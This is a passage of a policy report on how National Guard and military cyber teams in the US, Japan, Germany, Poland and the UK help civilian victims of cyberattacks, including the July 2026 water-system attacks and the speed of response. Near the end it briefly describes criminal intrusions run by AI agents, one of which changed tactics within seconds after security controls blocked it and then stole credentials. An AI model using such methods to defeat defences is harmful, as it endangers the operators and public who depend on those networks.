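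Carter's thank-you letter to the Guard goes further, crediting its members with keeping emergency services and the city payroll running. The city's own timeline gives weaker support for this. Police, fire and ambulance crews kept responding during the four days before the Guard arrived, and the payroll entries don't mention the Guard. The backup dispatch link is the best evidence for his claim, since officers had lost the normal one.

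Preparation seems to have mattered as much as skill. Lieutenant Colonel Brian Morgan, who directs cyber coordination for the Minnesota Guard, already had everyone's phone number, including contacts at the FBI and the Secret Service. Since 2023 his office has brought Guard members together regularly with the FBI and the state's technology agency. The city's chief information security officer, Stefanie Horvath, was also a senior officer in the Guard unit. She worked on the attack as a city employee, which linked the two sides closely but left the unit one specialist short, a conflict between job and unit that Estonia's volunteers also face.

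After St. Paul refused to pay a ransom, a criminal group called Interlock posted 43 gigabytes of files from the parks and recreation department. By 22 October, almost three months after the attack, the city had restored 75 percent of its systems.

### Winona County and earlier call-outs

Walz sent the Guard out again in April 2026, to Winona County in south-east Minnesota. He signed the order on 7 April, the day after an attack began there, according to DysruptionHub's *Winona County, Minnesota, gets Guard cyber aid* (2026). The Guard sent 15 specialists. Ben Klinger, the county's emergency management director, said that they let the county work "much faster, much more in-depth" and were also helping it find weaknesses in its network (CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack*). He was speaking during the recovery, so this is an early impression.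 The county had also been attacked in January, by different criminals as far as it could tell, which suggests that recovering from that attack had not made it a much harder target.

The governor's order stated that the attack had significantly impaired the county's ability to provide emergency services, while the county told residents that those services were still operating. Both can be true, but a governor has to show a serious need to call out the Guard, so the order may somewhat overstate the damage.

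The older call-outs date from before attackers could hand most of an intrusion to AI agents. In 2018, John Hickenlooper of Colorado became the first governor to declare an emergency over a cyberattack, and the governors of Louisiana and Texas did the same in 2019. According to StateScoop, a 2021 report counted more than 40 requests from governors to their Guard units for cyber help since 2018. Such requests had become fairly routine, but the count doesn't measure how much the teams achieved.

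### The attacks on water systems in July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Other states reported attacks within days. The FBI first counted seven states, and by early August the number had reached at least twelve, according to The Record's *Cyberattacks on water systems expand to 12 states*. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems and said all were operating safely (Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026)). *100+ Internet-Exposed Water Systems Faced Cyberattacks Last Month* (Alger, 2026) also lists Alabama, New Jersey, South Dakota and Georgia.

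SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA later said attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems nationwide during July. That figure includes attempts, so it isn't a count of utilities that lost control of their pumps.

The attackers concentrated on Rockwell Automation's Allen-Bradley controllers, a widely used brand, and often found devices with weak passwords or none, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). Many of the devices were connected to the internet through a cellular modem. CISA (2026) warned on 30 July that the attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and changed network addresses to disconnect the controllers. The intruders at the Polish wind and solar sites had used both methods.

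Utilities told the FBI about flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. After a pump station failed in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, the water authority told customers to boil their water until tests came back clean. Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, could not recall another time when so many targets were attacked at once with real effects on operations (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*).

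Iran is the likely culprit, but the US government has not formally blamed it. The United States had been at war with Iran since 28 February, and CISA had been warning since April that Iranian hackers were looking for this kind of controller. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) reports that intelligence agencies are confident Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps was responsible. According to its sources, the government held back because officials were still debating which group within the Corps had done it, and perhaps because some did not want to contradict President Trump, who blamed Minnesota's government instead. Some officials also acknowledged that the attackers might be impersonating Iran. Almost anyone could have logged into an exposed controller that had no password, so the technique doesn't identify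 the attacker.

### Who got the water running again

In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, an operator found one Monday morning that the pump at the treatment plant had stopped. The crew isolated the system, took manual control of the pump and restored a backup. Meanwhile the town drew on its water tower and the city asked residents to use less. Mayor Nate George put the outage at about 90 minutes, according to Noyes (2026), in *America’s Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*. The city reported nearly two hours, as WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* notes. (WaterWorld dates the outage to 13 July, two weeks earlier than other accounts.)

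Minnesota's technology agency led the wider response. It gave the utilities guidance and threat intelligence, and worked with the state's public safety department and police intelligence centre to help contain and repair the damage (Water Technology's *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*). The FBI investigated, and the Environmental Protection Agency, which oversees drinking water, held a public briefing. WaterISAC, the water industry's body for sharing warnings, held a call for its members.

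Neither these accounts nor those from other states mention a Guard team at a water utility. Someone may have sent a few people without announcing it, but a sizeable deployment would probably have made the news. Walz had called out the Guard for St. Paul and Winona County within the previous twelve months, so lack of familiarity can't explain the absence of a reported deployment. Three weeks after the attacks, Noyes, a Brookings Institution fellow, was still urging governors to put Guard cyber teams on standing orders for water emergencies.

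The nature of the attacks probably explains most of it. A crew that can switch to manual control, load a saved program and unplug a modem has little need for a team trained to search large office networks. Staffing was also an obstacle. Sending five people to each of the 30 Minnesota systems would have taken 150 people, more than four times as many as served in St. Paul.

A subtler attack would have been a better test. On 22 July CISA warned that Iranian hackers had altered the logic inside some controllers so that equipment could enter an unsafe state while the operators' displays looked normal. A town crew might not notice the changes or find every altered device, and could need outside specialists who understand the equipment. State officials told McLaughlin they still have a lot of work to do to see into local systems and hunt for hackers there. Guard teams could perhaps help with this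 between emergencies, but only if their members understand controllers and not only office computers.

### How much help is there to send?

The Guard has about 3,900 cyber specialists, an average of about 66 per unit based on its lobbying association's count of 59 units. The Minnesota Star Tribune counted only 23 in 2025, presumably because it used a narrower definition. At least ten states have no unit, and readiness varies among those that do. Maryland keeps a standing task force, while Minnesota relies on call-outs, though its legislature has funded regular coordination with the FBI and the state's technology agency.

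Guard members train for attacks on infrastructure at a yearly exercise called Cyber Shield. The 2026 exercise took place in Little Rock, Arkansas, in mid-July, with a team of Guard members playing the attackers (Ramirez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Cyber Shield 2026 validates Guard cyber readiness for critical infrastructure defense*). About two weeks later, real attackers hit a water utility in western Arkansas. The exercise can't have helped the utility much, because its problem was more likely an exposed controller than a shortage of trained soldiers nearby.

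Civilian help has shrunk. The Trump administration has cut CISA's workforce by roughly a third, according to Noyes, and a federal grant programme for state and local cyber defence has lapsed once and now depends on year-to-year extensions. California escaped the July attacks without disruption, but its emergency services office told McLaughlin that the federal cuts had weakened threat intelligence and technical support across the country. CISA still put out a useful warning within days of the attacks. It is hard to tell how many utilities read it or had anyone to act on it, since only about 420 of the country's roughly 151,000 water plants belonged to WaterISAC.

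State officials say they cannot fill the gap on their own. In a September 2026 report by their national association of chief information officers and GDIT, a technology contractor, they asked for more money, staff and federal support to protect water, energy and healthcare (Jones (2026), in *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*). Officials who run programmes usually want bigger budgets, and GDIT sells services to governments, so the report is weak evidence of how large the shortage is. Better evidence comes from the civilian Water Watch Center, a new source of free help, which more than 100 water systems contacted within about three months of its launch (Teale (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*).

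### Can anyone measure the Guard's success?

Most of the praise for Guard teams comes from the officials who asked for them. No independent reviewer seems to have compared St. Paul's recovery with that of a similar city that used only contractors. St. Paul also declined to explain how the attackers got in, so outsiders can't judge whether the Guard's work fixed the weakness they used. The recovery figure is hard to interpret too, because the city replaced some old applications that could not be restored, and a slow return to 100 percent may partly reflect a decision to modernise.

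In St. Paul, the Guard arrived four days after the first alarm and one day after the attackers tried to encrypt the servers. By then the city had shut down its network, and it had clean backups from 25 July that the attackers could not reach. The Guard probably shortened the recovery but arrived too late to limit the attack. None of the accounts of St. Paul, Winona County or the water attacks describes attackers using AI, so there is no real case yet of a Guard team facing an intrusion run by AI agents.

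Prevention is even harder to measure, although it might have achieved more in July 2026. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which keeps its water controls off the internet, was largely immune. Indiana, Maryland and New York have recent laws that require water systems to assess their cyber risks. Authorities knew of no related attacks in those states, but most states without such laws also reported none. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check for these weaknesses nationwide. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, a federal appeals court halted the rule, and the agency withdrew it. Some experts think the rule might have spared the Arkansas utility.

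Noyes wants Guard teams on standing state orders, linked by a mutual-aid agreement like the one power companies use after hurricanes. He also wants Congress to require every water system above a modest size to be able to run by hand for 72 hours and to prove it in a yearly drill. The July attacks are stronger evidence for the drill than for the Guard plan. In Braham, the people who knew the pump had it working again within two hours, when a Guard team might still have been on the road.

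## How do Japan, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom divide the work?

In St. Paul, soldiers worked inside the city's network with its permission. In Japan, civilians do most of the work inside companies' networks, while soldiers have been allowed since 1 October 2026, under strict conditions, to break into the servers that attackers use. Germany lets soldiers help a public body that has been attacked, but its constitution permits little more in peacetime. Poland's armed forces run one of the country's three national response teams, and that team mainly looks after military networks. In Britain a civilian agency leads, and ministers can lend it soldiers.

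### Japan: the police first, then the soldiers

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed two laws on 16 May 2025. *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a report by the American security company Recorded Future, describes both. The first requires operators to report attacks, lets the government analyse communications data and creates an independent oversight commission. The second amends older laws, including those that govern the police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's armed forces. Officials call the main new power "access and neutralisation", which means connecting to a computer that attackers are using and, for instance, deleting the harmful program on it.

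The police have the broader version of this power. The second bill as the government submitted it, 内閣官房's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, lets specially designated officers act when they find data or traffic used, or suspected of being used, in an attack. They may do so only if the need is urgent and inaction risks serious harm to life, health or property. They can order the computer's administrator to remove the program, or remove it themselves over the network. The Diet passed the bill after minor revisions to the package.

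The power covers any computer that sends or receives the harmful traffic or stores the harmful program, including an innocent company's hijacked router as well as a server the attacker rents. Unless the officers have good reason to think the machine is in Japan, only National Police Agency officers may act on it, and they must consult the foreign minister first.

In Japan, soldiers need an order from the prime minister before they can help defend civilian infrastructure against a cyberattack. The prime minister can give the order only if the attacker is outside Japan and the attack appears unusually organised and planned. The attack must also be likely to cause disruption that is hard to reverse and gravely endangers the country, and the forces must have technology or information that is indispensable for preventing this. The National Public Safety Commission, the civilian board that oversees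 the police, must request the soldiers or agree to their use. The order has to specify the attack, the computers to protect, the permitted measures, how long they may last and how the unit will work with the police.

Under the law, the Self-Defense Forces work jointly with the police against particularly sophisticated attacks. They use the same powers as the police, under the defence minister's command. The Record's description of the law as leaving such attacks to the forces is roughly right, but the police stay involved. The Defence Ministry's *規制の事前評価書* (2025), an assessment of the bill, records that the experts the government consulted wanted the police to go first and the forces to join when public order particularly required it, because the law deals with attacks that fall short of an armed attack on Japan.

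Soldiers don't need the prime minister's order to protect the forces' own computers. They also don't need it to protect computers that American forces use in Japan, if the Americans ask for protection and the defence minister considers it necessary.

Police officers and soldiers both need the oversight commission's approval before they alter a server. If there is no time to get it, for example because harmful traffic is already disrupting an important computer, they can act without approval but must notify the commission promptly. If the commission then finds fault, it can recommend corrective steps to the police chief or minister in charge, though the server will already have been altered.

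### What Japan has switched on so far

Japan's government reorganised its central cybersecurity bodies in July 2025 and set up the oversight commission in April 2026. Operators' reporting duties and the power to disable servers took effect on 1 October. Jiji Press's *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* reported that the cabinet chose this date in March. Operators have six months to register the systems they already had. The provisions on communications data must take effect by 23 November 2027.

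Police and soldiers can therefore disable a server perhaps a year before the government gains its main new way to find one. Until then, they depend on reports from operators, their own investigations and foreign partners. Recorded Future expects the hardest task to be connecting clues from different victims quickly enough to recognise a campaign. The company has an interest in saying so because it sells that kind of intelligence, but the Polish heating plant that blamed its contractors for an attack had this problem. Recorded Future also expects attackers to turn to foreign subsidiaries and small suppliers, which have no duty to report.

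None of this puts soldiers inside a Japanese company's network. The first law relies on operators' reports and on their agreement to share traffic to and from their own systems. After break-ins at dozens of companies and agencies in the autumn, the government announced a ¥10 billion (about $63 million) emergency package. According to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026), a "cyber rescue team" of public and private experts will give companies initial help after an attack. If national security may be at stake, the government will send a support team of officials from the Defence Ministry, the National Police Agency and the National Cybersecurity Office, Japan's civilian cyber agency.

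Prevention is also a civilian job in Japan. On 27 November the National Cybersecurity Office started an "outreach team", which picks organisations that look likely to be attacked, contacts them and checks for suspicious emails and weaknesses in their systems. It will have only a few dozen members, according to 日本時事新聞's *国家サイバー統括室に「アウトリーチ・チーム」発足* (2026), a report on a small Japanese news site. A team that small can't visit many of Japan's operators. Singapore wants its sectoral teams to make similar early, uninvited approaches, but Japan's team has no soldiers.

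### A power nobody has seen in use

No use of Japan's new power against an attacker's server is publicly known. Bogusz (2026) wrote in late October, in *Tokio aktywuje aktywną obronę cyfrową?*, that a break-in at a Japanese company might become the first test. The public may never hear of any use. Jxck (2026), a software engineer, explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* that the government does not announce such measures and that a company cannot request one.

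That second point separates Japan from every other country covered so far. In the others, an operator or a civilian authority usually starts the process by asking for help. A Japanese company can only report an attack, and the state then decides whether to act.

Three opposition parties joined the governing parties in voting for Japan's active cyber defence law in the lower house, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), whose writer testified as an expert on the bill and plainly favours it. Critics say the law breaches the constitution in two ways. First, the lawyer Yuichi Kaido calls neutralisation an unconstitutional pre-emptive attack in *能動的サイバー防御法案は、インターネット常時監視法案・サイバー版先制攻撃法案だ!* (海渡, 2025), and Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) raises a similar objection about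 servers abroad. Second, critics say monitoring violates the secrecy of communications.

The law treats neutralisation as a kind of police work, but its supporters sometimes weaken that case. テレ朝NEWS's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026) quotes a senior figure in the administration who compared neutralisation to the ability to strike enemy bases, and the Sasakawa article suggests that flooding an attacker's machines with traffic may sometimes be justified. The bill allows only measures that are normally necessary to prevent the harm, and the oversight commission will have to decide what that includes.

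The 2025 law allows monitoring of traffic that crosses Japan's borders or passes through the country, but the monitoring powers aren't yet in force. Jiji Press's *Japan Mulling Expanding Cyberdefense Monitoring to Domestic Comms* (2026) reports that on 9 November the government and ruling parties began serious discussions about extending these powers to communications between people inside Japan.

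### Germany: a constitution that starts with a ban

Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, may act for purposes other than defence only where the constitution, the Basic Law, expressly allows it (Article 87a). Most of the exceptions that apply at home in peacetime are in three paragraphs of Article 35.

The first obliges all federal and state authorities to help one another, which German lawyers call administrative assistance. Soldiers who lend skills or equipment under it aren't "deployed" in the constitutional sense, as long as they exercise no power over citizens. Repairing a server for its owner easily meets that test, for much the same reason that it isn't law enforcement under the American Posse Comitatus Act.

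The other two paragraphs concern natural disasters and especially grave accidents. One lets a state call for soldiers, and the other lets the federal government send them if the danger reaches beyond one state. The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that an "accident" can be caused deliberately. An attack that blacked out several states could therefore qualify, although this would be a new use of a provision that Germans associate with floods.

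Under Germany's general rules on administrative assistance, the requesting authority is responsible for whether the task is lawful, and the assisting authority is responsible for how the task is carried out. Soldiers remain under their own officers. The Bundeswehr can refuse a request if helping would seriously endanger its own work, and the requesting authority may have to reimburse its expenses. Article 35 covers only authorities, so a private power company would need a public body to make the request, as a private operator in Estonia would.

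These limits loosen once parliament declares a state of defence or the lesser "state of tension", each of which requires a two-thirds majority. Article 87a then lets the Bundeswehr protect civilian property as far as its defence mission requires. If a hostile state kept its attacks below the level at which politicians would vote for either declaration, the Bundeswehr would have only its peacetime powers.

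### The district that declared a disaster

On 1 July 2021, the German Defence Ministry (BMVg) paper *Der Organisationsbereich Cyber- und Informationsraum* (2021) described the Bundeswehr's cyber branch as an important part of the security of the whole state. A test came within days, when ransomware paralysed the administration of Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district in eastern Germany, leaving it unable to pay social benefits. According to Myra Security's *The lessons from the cyber disaster in Anhalt-Bitterfeld* (2021), the district had about 157,000 residents, and most of its work stopped for almost two weeks.

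The district declared a disaster, the first in Germany over a cyberattack. The declaration gave it access to federal aid for restoring its systems and finding the attackers, according to DW's *Rural German district declares disaster after cyberattack* (2021). Federal and state investigators took up the case, and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's civilian cyber agency, was also involved. The Bundeswehr later sent a small team of computer specialists to help with the recovery.

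The district declared a disaster under the law of its state, Saxony-Anhalt, but it did not need to do so to get the soldiers' help. Their work fitted the first paragraph of Article 35, under which a request from one authority to another is enough. The declaration probably helped by making a small administration's trouble look urgent to larger ones.

Anhalt-Bitterfeld is a weak precedent for defending critical infrastructure. The attack hit an office network, the damage was already done when the soldiers arrived, and they served as extra staff, as soldiers did in St. Paul four years later. The outside help did not undo the damage. DW's *Cyber attack leads to state of emergency* (2023) reported that the attack had wiped out 20 years of official emails and that even alarm systems had failed.

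### Germany's quarrel over who may strike back

The dispute in Germany is about which civilian body, if any, should be able to act against an attacker's servers. No one influential proposes sending the Bundeswehr into waterworks in peacetime. Averting danger is mainly the job of the sixteen states and their police. In 2022 Nancy Faeser, then interior minister, wanted to amend the Basic Law to give the federal government, and the BSI in particular, a stronger role. The amendment needed two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament and was never adopted.

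Faeser's coalition had also promised in 2021 to reject "hackbacks", meaning counterattacks on an intruder's systems. The coalition that took office in May 2025 promised instead to expand active cyber defence as far as the constitution allows. Its interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, has argued for giving the federal police and security agencies powers to disrupt attackers' infrastructure. Germany would then have something like the police powers in Japan's law, without the military ones.

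In 2024 the Bundeswehr made its cyber organisation a full service beside the army, navy and air force. This raised the organisation's rank within the armed forces but did not change Article 35.

### Poland: three teams and one map

Poland's 2018 Act on the National Cybersecurity System gives the military a permanent place in national cyber defence. It created three national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), each responsible for different organisations. CSIRT MON belongs to the defence minister and covers the armed forces, bodies under the ministry and companies of particular importance for defence. CSIRT GOV, run by the head of the Internal Security Agency, covers central government and the owners of officially listed critical infrastructure. CSIRT NASK, at a state research institute, covers nearly everyone else, from town councils to private citizens. CERT Polska, the team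 that reconstructed the attacks on the energy sector, is part of NASK.

Under this design, an organisation knows in advance which team will answer, which Americans have to settle each time. Whoever the victim is, though, CSIRT MON also handles incidents connected with national defence, and CSIRT GOV those connected with terrorism. In the most serious cases, a joint committee of the three teams and the government's crisis centre decides who coordinates the response. A separate law lets a provincial governor ask the defence minister for troops if a crisis overwhelms the civilian services, but lawmakers wrote it mainly for rescue and other physical work.

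The attacks of 29 December 2025 tested Poland's division of work. They came during a cold spell, and the larger of the two heating plants served nearly half a million customers. None of the victims was military, but an attempt to cut off heat in midwinter, probably on behalf of a hostile state, could have counted as an incident connected with national defence. Even so, CERT Polska, a civilian team, produced the public reconstruction of the attacks.

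The military's role is much harder to establish. No published account appears to mention soldiers at the wind farms or heating plants. CSIRT MON must share information with the other teams, and the armed forces' cyber command, founded in 2022, presumably looked for the same intruders on its own networks. Either the sharing or the search could have mattered a good deal, but according to public accounts, civilians did the repairs and forensic work.

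The case also shows why "connected with national defence" is an awkward trigger. CERT Polska linked the attackers' servers to a group that Western governments associate with the FSB, Russia's security service. ESET, a Slovak security company, examined the destructive program and attributed it, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. Both findings pointed to Russia, but even that took weeks to become public. If Poland had needed to identify the attacker before choosing a response team, the plants would have had no team on the day of the attack. Poland avoids this delay by choosing the team according to the victim, which is known at once.

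Poland's main domestic dispute is about suppliers. For years governments tried to pass an amendment that would implement the European Union's NIS2 directive on network security and let the state exclude equipment from "high-risk" suppliers, which most people took to mean Chinese ones. Parliament passed it in January 2026, within weeks of the attacks. President Karol Nawrocki signed it the next month but asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review it. The amendment keeps the three national teams. It also lets the digital affairs minister, a civilian, respond to a critical incident by ordering many organisations at once to take a protective step, such as blocking an address or installing an update.

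That power would have been more useful against the December attacks than any military unit. Dozens of sites had the same neglected firewalls and default passwords, so one order to fix them, with checks that owners complied, would have done more than a team of threat hunters at one plant.

### The United Kingdom: soldiers on loan

Britain has no law about soldiers and civilian networks. Its forces help at home under an arrangement called Military Aid to the Civil Authorities, which rests partly on the Crown's common-law powers and partly on a 1964 statute that allows service personnel to do urgent work of national importance. A government department requests help, and defence ministers decide whether to provide it. The civilian body must be unable to do the job, or to do it fast enough, and the government must first rule out help from other public bodies or private companies. The soldiers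 stay under military command but work towards the civilian authority's goals. In October 2021, for instance, military drivers delivered fuel to petrol stations that had run out.

In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) leads the technical response to a cyberattack. It is a civilian body within GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. This weakens the argument that soldiers bring better intelligence on foreign hackers, because Britain's civilian responders already work for the agency that gathers it.

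In 2017, the WannaCry program spread by itself through unpatched computers and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The NCSC, the health service's own technicians and the National Crime Agency handled the response. There is no publicly known case of British soldiers entering a private company's network to evict an intruder. They could do so with the owner's consent but would otherwise need a warrant, because the Computer Misuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime.

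Britain's operations abroad are the job of the National Cyber Force, which the government announced in 2020. Its staff come from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the ministry's science laboratory, so the unit answers to more than one minister. Like Japan, Britain mixes soldiers and civilians when it acts against an attacker's servers, but it does so permanently and under the laws on intelligence. It has no outside body like Japan's commission to approve each operation under a law written for the purpose.

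The UK's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command, with an initial version in place by the end of that year. The command is to lead the defence of military networks and coordinate offensive work with the National Cyber Force. The review didn't put it in charge of protecting power companies or hospitals. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced that November, works through civilian regulators and extends security duties to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' computers.

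British critics have mostly complained that the civilian side is too weak. In December 2023 a parliamentary committee on national security warned that a catastrophic ransomware attack could come at any moment, and called for responsibility for ransomware to move from the Home Office to the centre of government. The NCSC counted 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, and that was before the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. If several large operators needed help in the same week, ministers might well ask for soldiers. The request would be lawful, but the soldiers would probably never have worked in those networks.

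### The four arrangements compared

Helping inside a victim's network and acting against an attacker's server often have different triggers and commanders, so the table lists them separately for countries that distinguish between them.

| | Japan | Germany | Poland | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for military involvement | Prime minister's order after a grave, organised attack from abroad | Request from a public authority, or a disaster or grave accident | The victim is a defence body, or the incident concerns national defence | Request from a government department when civilian means fall short |
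| Command | Defence minister, jointly with the police | Bundeswehr officers, on a task set by the authority that asked | Defence minister for the military team; civilian teams lead elsewhere | Military officers, in support of the civilian lead |
| Consent | Not needed to disable an attacking server; operators' cooperation for help inside their networks | Request from an authority, plus the network owner's agreement | Operators must report serious incidents; hands-on help depends on their cooperation | Network owner's consent, or a warrant |
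| Power to act abroad | Yes, after consulting the foreign minister and normally with the commission's approval | None under Article 35 | None under the law on response teams; the armed forces have a separate cyber command | Yes, through the National Cyber Force under separate authority |

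## Can help that must be requested arrive in time?

In most of the countries covered so far, military cyber units wait for a request before they work on a civilian network, and they almost always need the operator's consent. This process takes hours or days. Intrusions have become faster, more numerous and cheaper to run, so a system that worked for one ransomware attack a year may not cope with several in the same week.

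### How fast intruders move

The best-known measure is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to a second. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, which it called 65 percent faster than in 2024. The fastest case took 27 seconds. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, instead measured how long intruders took to steal data. The fastest quarter of intrusions did so in 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). Unit 42 drew on more than 750 cases.

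Criminals who specialise in break-ins often pass their access to another group. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reports in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools while breaking in. The faster hand-off matters less here because such hand-offs appeared in only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

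Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, so most of that speed came from better organisation among criminals. Cases with AI agents followed in 2026. Inside the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation, an agent needed 29 seconds to change tactics after security controls blocked its first attempt. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls logins (Columbus, 2026, *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete*). CrowdStrike could reconstruct this because the attacker had left the agent's files in an open web directory.

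The FBI gives a longer interval for ARTEX, the free attack framework, with some intrusions going from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. Unit 42 investigated a break-in at a large company in which AI agents helped the attacker do weeks of work in under ten hours (Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*).

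Investigators publicise these cases because they are fast, and the companies mainly see attacks on their own customers, who buy protection from them. A typical intrusion is probably slower. Even so, planners should assume that a capable criminal with AI tools needs an afternoon for an intrusion, and sometimes much less.

### How long help takes

The National Guard arrived in St. Paul a few hours after the governor's order, which is about as fast as a call-out can be. Most of the delay came earlier, in the four days when the city's staff and a contractor were trying to contain the attack themselves.

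A team that needs no request can also be too slow. Computing's *European Commission breached* explains that CERT-EU, the security service shared by the European Union's institutions, monitors their networks day and night. On 30 January 2026 it found traces of an attack on the system that manages the European Commission's mobile devices. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the Commission said it contained the incident and cleaned the system "within nine hours". That is a good result, but nine hours is three times the FBI's figure for the quicker ARTEX intrusions, and the attackers may still have seen some staff contact details.

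An operator also has to recognise an attack before asking for help. Within a few days in mid-November 2026, Americans experienced a Microsoft 365 outage, an hours-long nationwide halt to flights and problems at major banks. Officials linked none of these to a cyberattack. Technical faults explained several incidents, but the causes of others remained unclear, according to *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026). Operators who asked for soldiers at every outage would soon exhaust them, but waiting for proof may waste the hours when help is most useful, as happened at the smaller Polish heating plant.

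Help sent on request will therefore rarely stop a fast attack, but it can shorten the recovery. St. Paul's recovery took months, so a team that arrived on the fourth day still had plenty to do. Ransomware groups now also target backups and the systems that manage virtual servers, according to Kutscher, which makes rebuilding slower and outside help more valuable.

### What can be settled beforehand

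Much of the delay is paperwork that people could finish before an attack. An operator can sign the access agreement, and reservists who work for a competitor can sign confidentiality terms at the same time. The agreement needs a yearly review because networks change, and it should name someone on duty at night who can activate it without calling the board.

Governments can do the same by delegating approval. A governor or minister could sign a standing order that lets a commander send a small team as soon as a listed operator reports a defined problem, such as losing control of its pumps. American commanders can already act before getting approval when lives are in danger, and Japan's police can alter a server before the oversight commission approves if there is no time to ask. Civilians would lose their chance to refuse at the start, so such an order should be narrow and expire within days.

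Having sensors already in place saves more time than having the paperwork already signed. Installing monitoring software took days in St. Paul, and a visiting team can see little until it is installed. Sensors already in place, as in Singapore, also help organisations recognise an attack. Mandiant found that organisations were the first to detect the intrusion in only 52 percent of its 2025 cases.

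A sensor's usefulness depends on its detection rules. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) contrasts an attacker who gained full control in three hours with government bodies that need weeks to put a new detection rule into service, because a change board must approve it first. A board could approve all changes of this kind once, in advance.

These arrangements are worth little unless they are tested. Kathy Hsu argues in FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) that a completed assessment can't establish whether today's defences and response procedures will work together, and she wants agencies and operators to run exercises judged against shared criteria. A simple first test would be to call the emergency numbers at night and see whether anyone answers.

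With all this in place, a remote team might start work within an hour or so of a call. That is still longer than the average breakout time, so the operator's own staff and whatever automatic controls they trust have to handle the initial containment.

### Two teams, eight incidents

Suppose a country has two military teams and each incident occupies one team for half a month, a reasonable guess given that the Guard spent 17 days in St. Paul. Together the teams can clear four incidents a month. If two arrive each month, the teams are busy half the time. If eight arrive, the backlog grows by four a month. After half a year, 24 victims are waiting, and the next one to ask for help would wait six months.

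| Teams available | Time per incident | Cleared per month | At two incidents a month | At eight incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Half a month | 4 | Half busy | Backlog grows by 4 a month |
| 2 | A quarter of a month | 8 | A quarter busy | Fully busy, no slack |
| 4 | Half a month | 8 | A quarter busy | Fully busy, no slack |
| 4 | A quarter of a month | 16 | One-eighth busy | Half busy |
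| 1 (the other is on a long case) | Half a month | 2 | Fully busy, no slack | Backlog grows by 6 a month |

Halving the time per incident helps as much as doubling the number of teams. The last row matters too, because Operation Cyber Guardian in Singapore lasted more than eleven months. One case that long would strain a comfortable arrangement even if the number of attacks did not rise.

The averages make the teams look more available than they are, because incidents don't arrive at even intervals. If incidents come at random and vary in length, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the wait. With two incidents a month, a third of victims find both teams busy, and the average wait across all victims is about five days. With three a month the average rises to about 19 days, and with three and a half to about seven weeks. Prompt help depends on the teams having idle time, though a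 finance minister might see teams that are idle half the time as wasteful.

Nobody publishes how many incidents would need such a team. The available evidence suggests that the threat is large, but it is imprecise. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that by September CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers had counted 26 adversaries using AI agents in 30 days. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles open to the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

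That last figure comes from the FBI alert in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which also describes a compromise that affected customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. The attackers then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts. Most attempts like these fail or need only a password reset. If one in a hundred had needed a team, the campaign would have produced about 22 incidents, more than five months' work for the two teams in the example.

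### Whom to help first

When more operators ask for help than there are teams to send, someone has to choose which to help first. Helping them in the order they call is simple, but it favours well-staffed operators, who notice trouble early, over a small waterworks that mistakes an attack for a broken pump.
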